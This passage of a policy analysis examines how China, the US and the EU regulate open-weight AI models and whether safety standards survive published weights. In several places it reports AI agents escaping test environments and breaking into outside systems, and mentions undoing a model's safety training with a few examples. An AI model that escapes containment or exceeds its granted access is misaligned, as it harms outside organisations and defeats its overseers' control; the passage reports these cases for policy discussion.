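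Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-linked account, announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not set out grounds for refusal. In practice the difference may be small, since few Chinese companies would publish a model after officials had objected.

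The evidence of registration is stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, while DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that MiniMax's registration covers recently released models and some unreleased ones. The unreleased models could not yet have had a public ranking, so the top-ten test could not have decided whether they needed to register.

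A founder of a Chinese AI start-up told 财联社 that companies had been cautious about foreign business because they previously had to judge the legal limits themselves. A clear procedure could therefore increase the number of Chinese models abroad. The founder sells to foreign companies, so has reason to welcome the rules, but the argument is plausible, and a control that companies find easy to satisfy can reassure their customers.

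The consultation closed on 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, so the thresholds are still proposals and the registration duty continues. That duty will show little about Beijing's intentions until officials delay or stop a release.

### How much control does Beijing want?

Before the draft appeared, Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese government had not decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping had urged countries in a July speech to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a final endorsement. Webster noted that the same speech also called for security and for measures against losing control of AI.

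Webster also concluded that officials cannot have considered the risk of publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 unacceptable, because Beijing could have stopped the releases by legal or other means. This assumes that officials looked at the releases and formed a view, but they may not have examined some of them. Registration makes the inference stronger for later models, because the ministry should now know about a release in advance.

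Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would lead Beijing to stop open releases. Identity checks and surveillance make it hard for anyone in China to reach a large audience unnoticed, and running the strongest models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. Webster thinks Beijing is more likely to stop releases if AI-enabled hacking threatens Chinese interests, and cites the British and American finding that K3 was well behind the best closed models. K3.1 Pro was closer, and its publication in November suggests either that officials had not yet reached their limit or that Moonshot's partial removal of hacking data satisfied them.

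In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected a policy under which companies could publish basic models freely, would submit the most advanced ones to security review and would keep the most sensitive in China. The draft similarly divides technologies into free, restricted and prohibited. But a company publishing one of the largest models would get a nearly immediate licence, which leaves little time for a security review. If the final catalogue keeps that procedure, the system will be looser for these models than Cheung and Wang expected.

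In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off foreign users but is using the draft to show that it can. This reading fits the text best. A government that wanted only to encourage openness could have left new open releases out of the controls, as it did with old ones. The reading would also explain why the ministry published generous terms while creating a duty to notify.

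The official explanations combine safety and trade. The ministry warned that a non-state group could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, an industry researcher said that listing AI technologies would help prevent proliferation, and the trade scholar Cui Fan said that the catalogue would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best technologies. Controls on chip designs or solar cells mainly serve trade, as does the control on unpublished weights sold to a single customer. The hacking entries could serve safety, but only if officials apply them to general models that companies want to publish.

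### The American dispute over Chinese models

The United States could not stop Moonshot from publishing, so the dispute in Washington was over what to do about models that Americans could already download. The case for acting began with the danger the models themselves might pose. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, treated China's advanced AI as a national security risk before K3 appeared.

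In July, after Moonshot announced K3, press reports described plans in the Trump administration to curb Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List. The White House had accused Moonshot of distilling an American model and using restricted chips, so officials could present the measures as a response to both misconduct and danger. Part of the AI industry replied with a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposed a blanket ban. His position is more persuasive than the same view from a company that builds its products on Chinese models, because Anthropic competes with those models and had made the most detailed accusations of distillation.

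By early December officials had opened an investigation into chip use, published the September advisory on distillation and tightened the rules on chips and remote access to them. None of this prohibited an American from downloading K3.1 Pro. A broader bill, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in January 2025, had already failed to become law. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and would have covered a student's free download as well as a company's purchase.

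Adding a company to the Entity List does not stop Americans from receiving its weights, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after Commerce had listed it. Listing Moonshot, one of the two threatened measures, would make it harder for the company to obtain American chips and other controlled items, which might slow its next model, but it would not remove copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

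Financial sanctions go further. When the Treasury puts a company on its main sanctions list, Americans generally may not deal with it, and foreign banks often avoid it too for fear of losing access to dollars. If Moonshot were listed, Americans could no longer pay it for its API, a commercial licence or technical support. Its revenue would fall, and it might spend less on training. The effect on safety is less certain. A company with no paying customers abroad has less to lose from foreign criticism of a careless release, and users who can no longer buy its monitored service may switch to the free weights.

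A piece in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, makes a related argument. It discusses Joe Khawam's plan for sanctions that escalate in phases against companies engaged in distillation, and Ryan Fedasiuk's account of the threats from Chinese open-source AI. It objects that shortages imposed from abroad make companies depend more on the Chinese government and give them more reason to serve its priorities. Webster also describes open releases as partly a response to a shortage of computing power, as do Cheung and Wang. If they are right, tighter chip controls give Chinese laboratories another reason to release their models openly. The controls may still be worthwhile if they slow training enough to outweigh this.

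### The exemption for informational materials

American sanctions usually depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency. Congress limited this power in 1988 and extended the limit in 1994, so the President may not use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format or means of transmission. The law's examples include books, films and CD-ROMs.

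The exemption has already obstructed a ban on Chinese software. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to restrict TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but two federal courts blocked the restrictions. They found that the government had probably exceeded its powers, because the measures would indirectly regulate the videos and other material that users exchanged. The government later dropped the policy, so no appeals court decided the question.

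No court seems to have decided whether model weights are informational materials. A developer could argue that they are a file of recorded numbers, published like a dataset. The Treasury could answer that they are software, which people run rather than read, and that the law's examples are all things people read, watch or listen to. Even if the developer is right, the Treasury's regulations protect only material that is complete when the transaction takes place. A published file would meet that condition, but paying Moonshot to adapt a model or using the model through its API probably would not. The Treasury might therefore be able to stop custom work and API access, which a developer can monitor, but not downloads, which nobody can monitor.

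A court decision about cryptocurrency may also make it harder to restrict published weights under IEEPA. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixed users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Part of the service consisted of programs that nobody could alter or switch off. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these programs were not the "property" of a foreign person, as IEEPA requires, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. Published weights are similar in that the developer cannot take them back. But the developer normally still claims copyright and may impose licence terms, so the Treasury could argue that the developer has a property interest in the weights.

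Congress could avoid both problems by passing a separate law, as it did against TikTok in 2024. That law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to support the app unless its Chinese parent sold it.

### Are weights speech?

If weights count as speech, a statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Vagle considers it unclear whether they do. Weights resemble source code in that researchers publish them, study them and build on one another's versions, but people learn almost nothing by reading them. A court could treat weights as the Sixth Circuit treated source code in *Junger*, and the case would then depend on whether the government's evidence justified the rule.

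The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and accepted the government's aim of keeping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users. This reasoning would support a ban on a Chinese chatbot that sends conversations to servers in China. It would give much less support to a ban on weights that an American company runs on its own machines, because no data has to reach the developer.

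The government would therefore need another justification, such as hacking, hidden faults in the model or dependence on a foreign supplier. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, but a law that banned them for that reason would target a point of view, and courts rarely uphold such laws. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, probably has no First Amendment rights of its own, but Americans who want to read, study or republish its work do.

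To justify a ban by the risk of hacking, the government would have to meet the test in *Junger* by showing that the harm is real and that the ban would reduce it. British and American tests of the models would help show the harm. Showing that the ban would reduce it would be harder, because attackers abroad would keep their copies and American criminals could ignore the ban. A court might accept a narrower rule more readily than a ban on possession. For example, a ban on using Chinese weights in systems that control power stations would address a more specific harm and apply to operators who are easy to identify.

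Requiring American developers to get a licence before releasing weights would be easier to justify in one respect, because officials would act while the weights were still secret. But a licence to publish is a prior restraint. If courts followed the reasoning in *Bernstein*, a lawful scheme would need clear grounds for refusal, a short time limit and quick judicial review. Very few developers train models with more than 10^26 operations, so officials could plausibly meet the time limit. However, they would have to explain to a judge what the model could do, and the government did not publish its evidence against Fable 5 in June.

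### Policing a ban on files

Congress could most easily enforce a ban through companies that distribute models. Hugging Face, an American company, would have to remove listed models, but users could then turn to ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, or to copies that other people share. K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 35 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second and would fit on one ordinary hard disk.

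Automatic filters could recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, and compression and fine-tuning, which people do for ordinary reasons, change most of the weights. Officials would then need a rule for when a modified Chinese model no longer counts as Chinese. If an American company doubled Qwen's training, a strict rule would ban the result, but a loose rule would let anyone evade the ban by fine-tuning a banned model slightly and renaming it.

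Investigators would find it even harder to detect use on a private machine. A model's answers do not reliably show which weights produced them, and the machine need not be connected to the Internet. The largest models are a partial exception. If a user rents 32 advanced chips to run K3, the cloud provider can see the rental, though not necessarily the model. Police could also find the files while investigating another crime and add a charge, but that would be too late to prevent the crime.

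Legitimate companies would mostly comply with a ban, because they have lawyers, audits and customers who ask what software they use. The burden would therefore fall on them. Under a ban, Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in, but the intruders would have been unaffected.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department barred Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its products in the United States and, after a grace period, from sending updates to American customers. It did not penalise people who kept the program. The ban was workable because antivirus software soon loses its value without updates from its maker, whereas an AI model keeps its abilities without them.

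### Rules for the government's own systems

Governments have much more freedom to choose what runs on their own computers. In early 2025 Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from state government devices, and the defence authorisation act for 2026 directed the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. These rules do not restrict what private citizens publish or read, and agencies can enforce them through contracts and inspections.

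The safety benefit of these bans depends on how an agency would have used the model. A ban on DeepSeek's app keeps official conversations off servers in China. That exposure largely disappears if an agency runs the published weights on its own machines, but a developer might have trained the model to write insecure code in certain circumstances, and testers might not notice. A procurement ban removes this second risk from government systems, but it does not stop criminals from using the same model to attack them.

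In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order could protect privacy, which was the authority's concern, but Italians could still download R1's weights and run them without sending DeepSeek any data.

Procurement rules can also help American suppliers, since an agency that may not buy a Chinese model will probably buy an American one. That may be a legitimate aim, but it should not count as a reduction in hacking risk. Requiring agencies to test every model for hidden faults, wherever it came from, would improve security more, though it would help American suppliers less.

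Requiring a federal licence for American open releases would have done little for safety in late 2026. If officials had refused to let Amazon publish Ergo, the best American open-weight model, Americans could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was already available and stronger overall. The requirement would matter more if an American developer planned to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones, or if Beijing stopped granting automatic licences for Chinese models.

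## Do open-weight models make global safety standards unenforceable?

If one capable developer ignores a global safety standard and publishes its model's weights, the standard cannot permanently keep a dangerous ability away from the public. The standard can still delay the ability's spread by some months and govern how companies train, test and use AI. Regulators began enforcing AI safety laws in the second half of 2026, but the investigations they have made public concern developers of closed models, so it is still unclear how well the laws work against a company that publishes its weights.

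### The holdout argument

People who think open weights make safety standards unenforceable usually reason in four steps:

1. A standard binds only developers in the states that adopt it.
2. A capable model published anywhere is available everywhere.
3. Nobody can recall it.
4. One developer who ignores the standard therefore defeats it for everyone.

Standards can legally bind developers outside the states that adopt them. The European Commission explains that the EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based and even if the model is free. Its *General FAQ* counts offering a download as placing a model on the market, so Moonshot has legal duties in Europe. Whether the EU can enforce those duties depends on what a developer has to lose there. The EU has leverage over a company with European customers, but almost none over an anonymous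 group that posts a file.

Anyone can download a published model, but not everyone can run it. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had data centres offering AI chips. This limits a government that wants to run a large model on its own territory more than it limits a criminal, who can rent chips abroad.

Nobody can recall published weights, but the harm they can do may shrink over time. A model that finds flaws in this year's software is less useful to attackers once those flaws are fixed. To keep undermining the standard, the holdout has to keep publishing better models. It needs chips for that, and perhaps answers from closed models to train on, so closed developers who block distillation may also slow it down.

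The conclusion also depends on what the standard is for. Protection against misuse is what economists call a weakest-link problem, because attackers can choose the least protected model. With accidents, though, each careful developer reduces the total number. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because OpenAI had failed to contain them during a test. Following a good containment standard would have made the break-in less likely, whatever Moonshot published that month. Open-weight developers need such standards as well. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that researchers found Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

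### Who controls each stage

A government can apply a rule at several points between a model's training and its use. The table shows who controls each one.

| Stage | Who controls it | What a rule can require | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, chip suppliers, large cloud companies | Notice of large runs, security, testing | Runs in states without the rule, models below its threshold |
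| Release | The developer | Tests or permission before publication | Models published from elsewhere |
| Hosting of files | Hugging Face, ModelScope and similar sites | Removal of particular models | Private copies, foreign sites, altered versions |
| Large-scale inference | Cloud companies, owners of large clusters | Customer checks, records of use | Small models, privately owned chips |
| End use | Businesses, public bodies, individuals | Care in sensitive uses, no criminal use | People who hide what they do |

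Training is the most concentrated stage. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and China had about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites. If the two governments cooperated, they could observe most large training runs.

Governments often have the power to act when a model is released but don't use it on open models. MacCarthy reports that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during testing, and in August Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the successor from the same review.

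Websites and cloud companies are easier to regulate than their users. MacCarthy argues that people who want a banned model would mostly have to get it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service, and that American law reaches both. Sharma writes that the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. MacCarthy's argument holds for ordinary businesses and careless criminals, but a determined group can obtain the model file elsewhere.

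Moonshot also has some control over hosting. According to Sharma, its licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and Moonshot could make monitoring or filtering a condition of that agreement. The clause is probably meant to raise revenue, but a regulator could ask the company to use it for safety.

### Duties that end with release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see or control the copies, so it cannot fulfil some of its duties even if the law still imposes them. It can still fulfil duties to test the model and describe its training data, because it does this before publishing.

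Businesses and public bodies that use AI have the same duties no matter who published the weights. A hospital that uses AI to sort patients has the same obligations whether the system runs on GPT or on a downloaded Chinese model. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk uses, prohibited practices or transparency duties.

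Some of these duties have yet to start. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images of people or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. Gomes adds that businesses deploying a modified model can be liable for harm under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

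These rules should work fairly well against an app that undresses people in photographs, because the operator needs customers and a way to take payment. They work much less well against an offender who makes the images at home. Similarly, a duty on deployers makes a bank run its model carefully, but hackers who attack the bank will not comply with it. The rules remain enforceable when weights are open, but they mostly address a different harm from the one in the holdout argument.

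### What the EU requires of open models

The AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models, unless the models are powerful. Article 53 of the Act exempts developers from two documentation duties if their licence lets people use, change and share the model and they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. The European Commission's FAQ adds that developers must not charge for the model, and that exempt developers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. All exempt developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

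The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties as developers of closed models. They must notify the Commission, test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protecting against theft becomes pointless once the developer releases the weights.

It can be hard to tell whether a model falls under the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules, as Kimi K3 shows. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used to train K3. The model uses 104 billion weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per weight per token. If Moonshot had used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for K2, the total would be 6 × 1.04×10^11 × 1.55×10^13, or about 9.7×10^24 operations. That is just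 below the threshold, and later stages of training or a larger dataset would probably push it over. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models.

Most people who modify a model don't take on a developer's duties, because under the Commission's guidelines those duties apply only to modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2×10^25 operations, that would be 4×10^24. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The threshold sensibly exempts small companies that adapt a model to their language or trade, but it also means that nobody has a developer's duties for the version without safeguards.

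Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues that the Act's main duties arise only when a developer places a model on the market. A closed developer can still fix or withdraw its model then, but an open-weight developer no longer can. The duty to notify can arise earlier, because a developer has two weeks to notify after learning that a model will cross the compute threshold.

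### Enforcing the Act against a company with no European office

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties against companies anywhere. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could be a large part of its revenue.

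If a Chinese developer published a model with systemic risk and ignored the EU AI Act, the Commission could send a formal request for information, repeat it if the company did not answer, and then impose a fine. The fine would be hard to collect, because Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce it. The Commission would have to rely on any assets the company had in Europe, or on the company's wish to do business there.

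Companies differ a lot in how much foreign business they could lose. Huxiu reported in August that the German manufacturer Siemens was working with Alibaba's cloud business to build Qwen into its engineering software, so Alibaba has European customers it would not want to lose. Sharma writes that Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released K3, so Moonshot may also have foreign sales to protect. A lab with no foreign revenue could ignore the fine.

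Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can, as a last resort, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned this power in September when journalists asked about the summer's incidents. Withdrawing a closed model would cut off European users. An open-weight developer could delete its official copy and stop serving European customers, but Europeans who had already downloaded the weights would keep them.

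A developer might try to avoid the EU AI Act by forbidding Europeans to use its model. Meta's licences for some Llama models withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. *EU AI Act unpacked*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a business that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the model's provider. Regulators can reach that business because it sells in Europe, but it would have to document and test a model it did not train, perhaps without knowing what data the model was trained on. Many businesses would probably choose another model, so the rule could discourage use of the original one without any action against its developer.

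### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Under the law, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so publishing weights triggers the law's duties. Developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

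The framework has to cover how a company secures its unreleased weights, which suits an open-weight developer because the duty ends once the weights are published. But the law does not prohibit the company from publishing a model with an alarming assessment.

SB 53 may not cover the leading open-weight models. By the same arithmetic, a model like K3 would reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations only after about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times K2's training data. Huxiu notes that extra training counts towards the total, so K3.1 Pro comes closer than K3. The $500 million revenue threshold also excludes Z.ai and MiniMax, which reported far lower sales for 2025, but not Alibaba, whose revenue is far higher.

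New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed forbade developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Open-weight developers would have had to judge that risk before releasing weights, which they cannot recall. The amended act instead requires disclosure, as California does, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. In both states, an open-weight developer that honestly reports a dangerous model can still publish it.

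### Enforcement so far

No authority seems to have penalised a developer under an AI safety law for publishing weights. The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft and monitor use after release, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission did not name the companies, so some may publish open weights.

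The known investigations concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had attacked outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these cases as the first test of the EU's AI rules. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

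The Commission's choice is understandable, since the incidents were serious and both companies do business in Europe. Its resources are also limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An open letter from November, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urged the EU to learn to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. With open weights, officials can test a model without the developer's cooperation, as American and British institutes now do, but they cannot work out its training compute from the weights alone.

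Chinese authorities have taken an interest in open-weight developers, but for other reasons. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. China also screens models before developers may offer them to the Chinese public, which Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes as a check on content. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that China's rules on generative AI covered open and closed models but paid less attention to dangerous abilities. The Chinese government could therefore extend its existing pre-release screening to cover hacking or biology.

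### What Chinese developers have published on safety

Chinese developers have published more on safety than the holdout argument might suggest. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Z.ai has since helped write the risk framework with Concordia AI, and Moonshot published its disappointing results from filtering K3.1 Pro's training data. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot also warns in its K3 release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous.

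Developers still do not follow a common standard. GLM-5.3's refusals were weak, and Casper and colleagues knew of no Chinese developer that had reported testing for hostile fine-tuning. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content by August, but no major Chinese model developer was among them, according to Huxiu. Western developers have also fallen short. Meta published its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues point out.

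### How much time a standard buys

Suppose every developer except one agrees to keep a new hacking ability behind safeguards, and the first of them releases a model with that ability on 1 January. If the holdout trails by three months, it publishes an equivalent around 1 April. If it trails by six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimated in October for hacking, it does so around mid-July. The standard protects only against misuse that needs the new ability, and only until the holdout publishes. The next advance starts another delay, so attackers stay several months behind for as long as the holdout does.

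The delay depends heavily on which developer holds out. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. The delay would be considerably longer if every Chinese developer complied and only Amazon did not. The standard would add no delay compared with today if the holdout were already the fastest open-weight developer and the others would have kept their models closed anyway.

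Defenders can use the time before the open model arrives to repair software. Suppose they use the closed model to find a flaw and publish a repair after 30 days, and the open model arrives after 90 or 195 days. In one group of machines, half of those still exposed get the repair every 30 days. In the other, such as factory controllers, half get it every 180 days. The table shows the share still exposed when the open model arrives.

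| Open model arrives after | Machines that update quickly | Machines that update slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 25% | 79% |
| 195 days | 2% | 53% |

The update rates are assumptions, but they show why the same delay can help browser users a lot and do little for a water company. The calculation also overstates the standard's benefit. Lee's Firefox experiment showed that attackers can already work from published repairs, so they may not need to wait for the next open model. Defenders also need timely access to the closed model, and its safeguards may block their requests, as Hugging Face found in July.

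Some useful defensive work does not depend on access to the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be fairly easy to detect. An organisation could fix its passwords and install monitoring in three months, although most have had years to do so.

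A delay of this length would achieve much less against biological weapons. Defenders can fix a software flaw once they know about it, but they cannot prepare a vaccine for an unknown virus. The first Covid-19 vaccine authorised after a large trial came about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. A gap of three or even seven months would be too short to develop one. If open models ever gave novices serious help with biological weapons, a standard that only delayed that help would be close to a failure.

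### How far the encryption precedent applies

Far fewer organisations can train a leading AI model than could write an encryption program, and nearly all of those that have trained one are in the United States or China. If both countries enforced a standard, few developers of leading models would fall outside it.

Better training methods weaken this advantage. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, a cluster of 10,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. If K3 needed only slightly more operations than that, several companies outside the two countries could afford a similar run, though they would still need the data and the researchers. A standard that relies on monitoring large clusters has to keep lowering its threshold, which brings in more developers and makes the standard harder to agree on and enforce.

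Users could run PGP on a home computer, whereas K3 costs about $560,000 a year to run continuously on rented chips. That cost should fall. Gomes cites Stanford figures showing that hardware costs drop by about 30% a year, which would bring it to about $275,000 in two years. The same figures show that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years, partly because smaller models became as good as older large ones. At that rate, an ability that costs $560,000 a year today would cost about $2,000 a year in two years. Cost therefore keeps individuals from running the largest open models only for a limited time, much as the capability gap does.

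Encryption software also stays useful longer than a hacking model. A sound encryption program from the 1990s with long enough keys can still protect a message, so a single release permanently damaged the controls on encryption. An old hacking model loses value as people replace the software it can attack. AI regulators can therefore recover from one bad release, which encryption regulators could not do, provided the next model is not released the same way.

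### The case on each side

The most persuasive argument that standards are unenforceable rests on the current market. The strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and Beijing proposes to let them publish almost automatically. Their models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. A safety standard that only Western companies obey would delay their models, make them more expensive, and send more users to Chinese models, where misuse is harder to detect. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

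MacCarthy replies that a law does not have to stop everyone to be worth having. Governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people obtain both, and a ban on dangerous models would push them into places that ordinary users avoid. The comparison with abuse material is less encouraging than MacCarthy suggests, because offenders already produce it with downloaded image generators. But keeping dangerous models off the main websites and cloud services would stop some careless or impulsive misuse. It would least affect the most capable attackers, including foreign governments.

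The better argument for standards is that only a few governments would need to agree on them. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are hard for American and European regulators to control, but Chinese officials can summon them, require tests or refuse permission to publish. The United States has similar power over its own developers. If the two governments enforced the same limits, breaking them from elsewhere would take money, chips and expertise that few other countries have. On this view, the main obstacle to enforcement is the lack of agreement between governments rather than the technology.

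That argument is stronger in principle than in practice. As of early December 2026, China has published no limit on hacking or biological ability above which an open model cannot be released, and the United States has none for its own developers either. Without such a limit, other governments can delay the spread of dangerous abilities but cannot prevent it. The argument would be much more convincing if Beijing refused, on safety grounds, to let a company publish a model, because that would show that the state with the most capable open-weight developers was willing to enforce a standard against them.

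## Which responses can still work?

Governments can still help defenders repair their systems before attackers catch up, set rules for companies that run models for other people, and limit the supply of chips for the next large training run. These responses are the most likely to work, and none of them depends on keeping a published model from spreading. Testing open models before release could achieve more than any of these if it covered the strongest ones, but the strongest open models are Chinese, and the American review leaves out open models altogether.

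### Testing before release

President Trump created the American review on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing or publishing a model.

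In August officials showed AI companies the detailed framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. During the review, developers would have to limit their employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it. As of September, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

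The review is less voluntary than it looks. MacCarthy points out that a company that declines may face export controls instead, and Commerce imposed them on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. This threat matters less to Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

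Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models to the review. Officials do not seem to have done so by early December. Excluding these models makes little sense as a safety measure, because the review is the last chance to act on an open model. Amazon, Meta and the start-up Reflection AI all develop open-weight models in the United States, and officials could review those without Beijing's help.

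Smaller developers have reasonable fears about such a review. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework, and that smaller and open-source laboratories worried the rules would entrench closed models. A secret threshold would be a particular problem for a start-up that cannot tell whether its next model will cross it. Officials could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the threshold and keeping only the test questions secret.

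A developer can also give outsiders time by releasing a model in stages. The British and American institutes tested K3 before its weights came out, but they could run only a few tests, and nobody had agreed beforehand which result would stop the release.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which developers would open a model only when credible evidence showed that they could reduce its risks, and would otherwise withhold it or restrict access. Most users would lose little, because weak models would pass quickly. It is harder to decide how much proof to demand for strong models. Tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could get out of a model, so a regulator that insisted on certainty would block every strong release, but accepting developers' own tests might let them all through.

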